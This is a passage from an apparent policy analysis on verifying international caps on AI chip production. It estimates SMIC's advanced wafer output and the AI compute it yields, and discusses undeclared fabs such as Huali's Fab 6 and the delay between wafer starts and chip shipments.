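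An error of 8% would be tolerable in many agreements, but the method depends on conditions that an agreement could disturb. TSMC publishes these figures for its investors and could stop. The method also assumes market prices. A foundry under government direction could charge a favoured customer almost any price, and dividing its revenue by a normal price would then give the wrong number of wafers. Revenue also comes only from wafers shipped, so the estimate leaves out those that the fab scrapped or kept.

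### Estimating SMIC's wafers

SMIC's public figures don't allow the same calculation. AnySilicon, an industry site, reports that 78.2% of SMIC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from 300-millimetre wafers, but these wafers carry everything from simple controllers to Ascend dies. SMIC gives its total capacity as 1.097 million wafers a month, measured in 200-millimetre equivalents. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so even 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be only 12% of the total.

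SMIC's monthly capacity rose by 19,000 wafers during the quarter, measured in 200-millimetre equivalents. Management reported adding 8,000 300-millimetre wafers a month, which equals 18,000 of the smaller wafers, so the two figures roughly agree. Neither figure shows which process the new lines run.

Analysts and journalists therefore rely on industry sources and their own models. SemiAnalysis published its estimates in September 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises a Nikkei report that gives a much lower figure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives a figure for a wider group of processes.

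| Source | What the figure covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026 |
| TrendForce, citing Nikkei | China's output at the 7nm and 5nm level | Under 20,000 in early 2026; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| Tom's Hardware | Combined capacity at 22nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

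Nikkei's figure for the whole country is less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC alone. Nikkei's figure measures output and SemiAnalysis's measures capacity, so idle machines could account for part of the gap. But James reports that SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so its advanced lines would have to be running far below the rest for idle machines to explain the gap. The Tom's Hardware range is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate, which would leave little or no capacity for processes between 22nm and 7nm.

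Later evidence tends to support the lower figures but does not settle the matter. SemiAnalysis expected that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of 2025. Yet in December 2025 TrendForce warned that a shortage of SMIC capacity could hold back Cambricon, and in July 2026 Liang and Li called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design capability. If Huawei has reserved most of SMIC's output, other designers could face a shortage even if total output is high. The *Financial Times* reported that SMIC would double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. No public figure from 2026 confirms that SMIC reached 60,000 wafers a month.

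Estimates of finished chips differ even more. The US officials' ceiling of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 is a quarter of the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis expected. SemiAnalysis included chips with TSMC-made dies from Huawei's die bank, which the officials may have excluded. Even that would not reconcile the figures, because SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies that year, and 200,000 chips would need roughly half a million at most, even after packaging losses.

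Forecasts for 2026 also conflict. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies, a total that includes dies already in stock. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips would require about 3 million dies, since each chip contains two.

The number of dies that fit on a wafer can rule out some claims about output. SemiAnalysis writes that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But only about 78 of the 910C's dies fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers hold about 1.56 million, including the ones that fail. At a yield of 30%, that would be about 470,000 good dies a month, or 5.6 million a year, so SemiAnalysis probably meant a yearly figure.

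### What machine deliveries and electricity add

Chipmaking machines are large and expensive, and few companies make them, so their sales show where someone is building a fab and how big it might be. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on such equipment in 2024. That made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, two years after it had bought almost none. Spending on this scale is good evidence that Huawei intends to make chips in large numbers.

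Deliveries are a much weaker guide to current output. Chinese companies have bought machines years ahead of need because they expected tighter export controls. SMIC warned that equipment it had already acquired might not become full production capacity in 2026, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. A machine's model number also doesn't show which process it will run. SemiAnalysis notes that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that some Chinese fabs may still buy, can run both 7nm-class and older processes. Foreign sales records will also show less as Chinese fabs buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei-backed SiCarrier.

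Electricity use is most informative when a fab is supposed to be closed. Barnett and colleagues suggest using power monitoring and satellite images to verify a shutdown. In a working fab, the air-cleaning systems and many of the machines draw power whether or not the line is full, so consumption is a poor measure of output. It also doesn't show whether the wafers hold phone processors or AI chips. No public estimate of SMIC's wafer output appears to rely on the company's power use.

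### Most advanced wafers are not for AI

Even a perfect wafer count would say little about AI unless inspectors knew what the wafers carried. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced chip supply went to AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025:

| Component | Four designers together | Nvidia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers at 3nm to 5nm | about 10% | 7.4% |
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 58.5% |
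| HBM, by value | about 90% | 69.3% |

The logic share is about 10%, or roughly 380,000 of 3.8 million wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the logic share at about 12%, and the packaging and HBM shares above 90%. There, Epoch AI assumes a longer delay between wafer and chip, and so compares AI demand with an earlier, smaller wafer supply. By both estimates, the four designers used around 400,000 wafers.

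A cap on all advanced wafers would therefore affect phones and computers first. A 20% cut would remove about 770,000 wafers a year, twice as many as the four AI designers used. Those designers could probably keep all of their wafers by paying more, because logic accounted for only $7.0 billion of the $52.1 billion they spent on chip components in 2025. If wafer prices doubled, their component costs would rise by about 13%. A phone maker with thinner margins would find the higher price much harder to absorb.

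Packaging and memory are more closely tied to AI, so inspectors would learn more from monitoring them. The four designers took 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025, but 83% to 86% later in the year as TSMC expanded its lines. Their share of HBM rose to 97% in the fourth quarter. A cap on either one might limit production in one year but have no effect the next. Neither cap would cover every AI chip, since Cerebras's processors have no HBM and some of Huawei's use other memory.

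TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so outsiders must estimate it too. Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures. It estimated that Google used 81,000 packaging wafers in 2025. JP Morgan's estimate was 96,000, but that figure is for Google's partner Broadcom and may include chips for other customers. Packaging wafers carry interposers or finished assemblies, so an inspector should not add them to the count of logic wafers.

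A cap on AI wafers alone would avoid harming phone makers, but inspectors would have to identify every design a fab produces. They could start before production. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes working with the three main suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The foundry also knows who is preparing a chip for it, because designers need files from the foundry that describe its process. Once production begins, inspectors could rely on die photographs and teardowns.

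Some designs would be hard to classify. Phone processors contain small neural-network cores, and the switches that connect AI chips do no AI arithmetic. Companies' own labels help little. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC said demand for "AI-related chips" had grown faster than expected, but its examples were specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which manage electrical power. An analyst who treated that revenue as sales of AI accelerators would badly overestimate China's compute.

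A cap that covers only AI wafers also leaves a party with a large reserve of capacity that it could convert to AI chips. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors and Ascend dies on the same processes, so it could switch lines from phone processors to Ascend dies. If SMIC used all 45,000 wafers a month in SemiAnalysis's figure for 910C dies, at a 30% yield, it would produce about 12.6 million good dies a year. Most of them couldn't be used in working chips because of the shortage of HBM, which is another reason to monitor memory as well as wafers.

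### From a wafer count to total compute

An outsider who wants to turn an estimate of SMIC's wafers into AI compute needs several more figures:

compute made per year = wafers per month × 12 × AI share × die area per wafer × die yield × packaging yield × compute density

The calculation below uses published figures for SMIC around the end of 2025. Output ranges from 20,000 wafers a month (Nikkei) to 45,000 (SemiAnalysis). For the AI share, Zafar reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that SMIC made 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis gives a ceiling of 20,000. Dividing both by 45,000 gives 16% to 44%. Reported yields for large dies range from 20% to 40%. Compute density ranges from 0.53 to 0.68 TFLOPS per square millimetre, which covers both the 910C and the newer Ascend 950.

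The area of complete dies per wafer is fixed at 52,000 square millimetres and the packaging yield at 75%. With the middle value for every other term, SMIC's AI wafers would provide about 640,000 H100-equivalents a year. The last column shows how much that total changes when only one term varies.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low | Total, thousand H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
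| Advanced wafers per month | 20,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 2.3 | 430–970 |
| AI share of those wafers | 16% | 27% | 44% | 2.8 | 380–1,050 |
| Die yield | 20% | 28% | 40% | 2.0 | 460–920 |
| Compute density, TFLOPS/mm² | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 570–730 |

The AI share contributes the most uncertainty, followed by the number of wafers and then yield. Compute density contributes the least because Huawei's recent chips are so similar. The total ranges from about 160,000 H100-equivalents, with every term at its low value, to about 2.5 million, or 16 times as much, with every term at its high value.

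The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they were independent, the combined range would be closer to a factor of 4.4, from about 300,000 to 1.35 million. But the first two terms are linked, since Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers would be 35% of Nikkei's 20,000 and only 16% of SemiAnalysis's 45,000. It is better to estimate AI wafers directly, because SMIC's total wafer output is of little use here. A range of 7,000 to 20,000 AI wafers a month gives 350,000 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents, a factor of about seven.

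Inspectors inside the fab would remove the largest errors. Suppose they counted the wafers, identified every AI design, and found 8,100 AI wafers a month, the middle estimate. If they knew only the published ranges for yield and compute density, the total would lie between about 410,000 and 1.04 million H100-equivalents. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from yield. If the inspectors also counted working dies, the range would shrink to about 30%, and tests on a few sample chips could narrow it further.

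Inspectors wouldn't need all of this to enforce a cap on the area of complete AI dies. They could verify compliance exactly from the wafers and the designs, but they would still be unsure how much compute the cap allows.

The same chain of calculations would be circular for TSMC. Epoch AI calculates the AI share of TSMC's wafers from the number of chips sold and assumed yields, so anyone who wants to know the compute in those chips can estimate it directly from the sales figures.

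### Fabs that nobody declared

All these estimates assume that outsiders know which fabs make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert fabs infeasible today, but expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need less compute, because a smaller and simpler plant would then be enough. They add that such a plant would still be easier to find than a data centre of matching size.

A known fab with an undeclared process is a more immediate problem. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali, a foundry in China's Hua Hong Group, was preparing 7nm production with Huawei's help at Fab 6 in Shanghai. According to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), which carries the report, the company's website lists Fab 6 as a plant for 22nm and 28nm chips. Satellite images would show the same building before and after the change.

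Huali planned to reach a few thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. If it made 3,000 wafers of 910C dies a month at SMIC's 30% yield, it could supply about 316,000 accelerators a year, more than US officials thought Huawei could make in 2025. A new line would probably have a lower yield at first, and the chip designer would still need memory for the accelerators. Reuters also reported that Biren was using the line for prototypes.

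In April the US Commerce Department acted on the government's suspicions about Hua Hong by telling three machine suppliers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, to stop shipments to two of the group's plants. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) identifies the plants as Fab 6 and Fab 8a. Fab 8a does not appear on Huali's website and was reportedly still under construction. Outsiders can therefore learn of a fab that its owner has not announced, at least while the fab depends on foreign machines.

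Reuters could not determine how Huali developed its process. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's. The origin would matter little for a national cap, because dies from either foundry would count against China's allowance. But an inspector would need access to every plant with a 7nm process. Huawei reportedly plans to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, so an inspector who monitored only SMIC could record a fall in AI wafers while China's total stayed the same or rose.

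Nikkei names two more companies linked to Huawei: PengXinWei, which runs pilot production lines, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. The *Financial Times* reported that three plants dedicated to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC then did on similar lines. It is unclear who owns the plants, and Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans for its own fabs. An agreement should therefore require a declaration for each site and process, regardless of who owns the plant.

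### The weeks between wafer and chip

Factories finish wafers months before the chips made from them ship. Epoch AI estimates a gap of ten weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, though a separate Epoch analysis uses about 16. Using the ten-week figure, Epoch assigns 77% of the wafers behind one quarter's chip sales to the previous quarter. An inspector who compared wafers and chips from the same quarter would therefore find a mismatch whenever production was growing, even if nobody had cheated.

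A ban on new wafer starts would also take months to stop the supply of chips. If SMIC started 8,100 AI wafers a month and each took three months to finish, about 24,000 would be in process when the ban began. At the middle yield, they would become roughly 200,000 Ascend 910Cs unless the agreement also required SMIC to stop processing them or destroy them.

The delay between starting wafers and shipping chips helps inspectors when a party tries to break out of an agreement. If SMIC switched its phone-chip production lines to Ascend dies, the new lots would appear in the fab's records immediately, but the first chips would not ship for about five months, so other governments would have that long to respond. A stockpile of finished but unpackaged dies would cut the warning to about eight weeks, if the party also had the memory to package with them.
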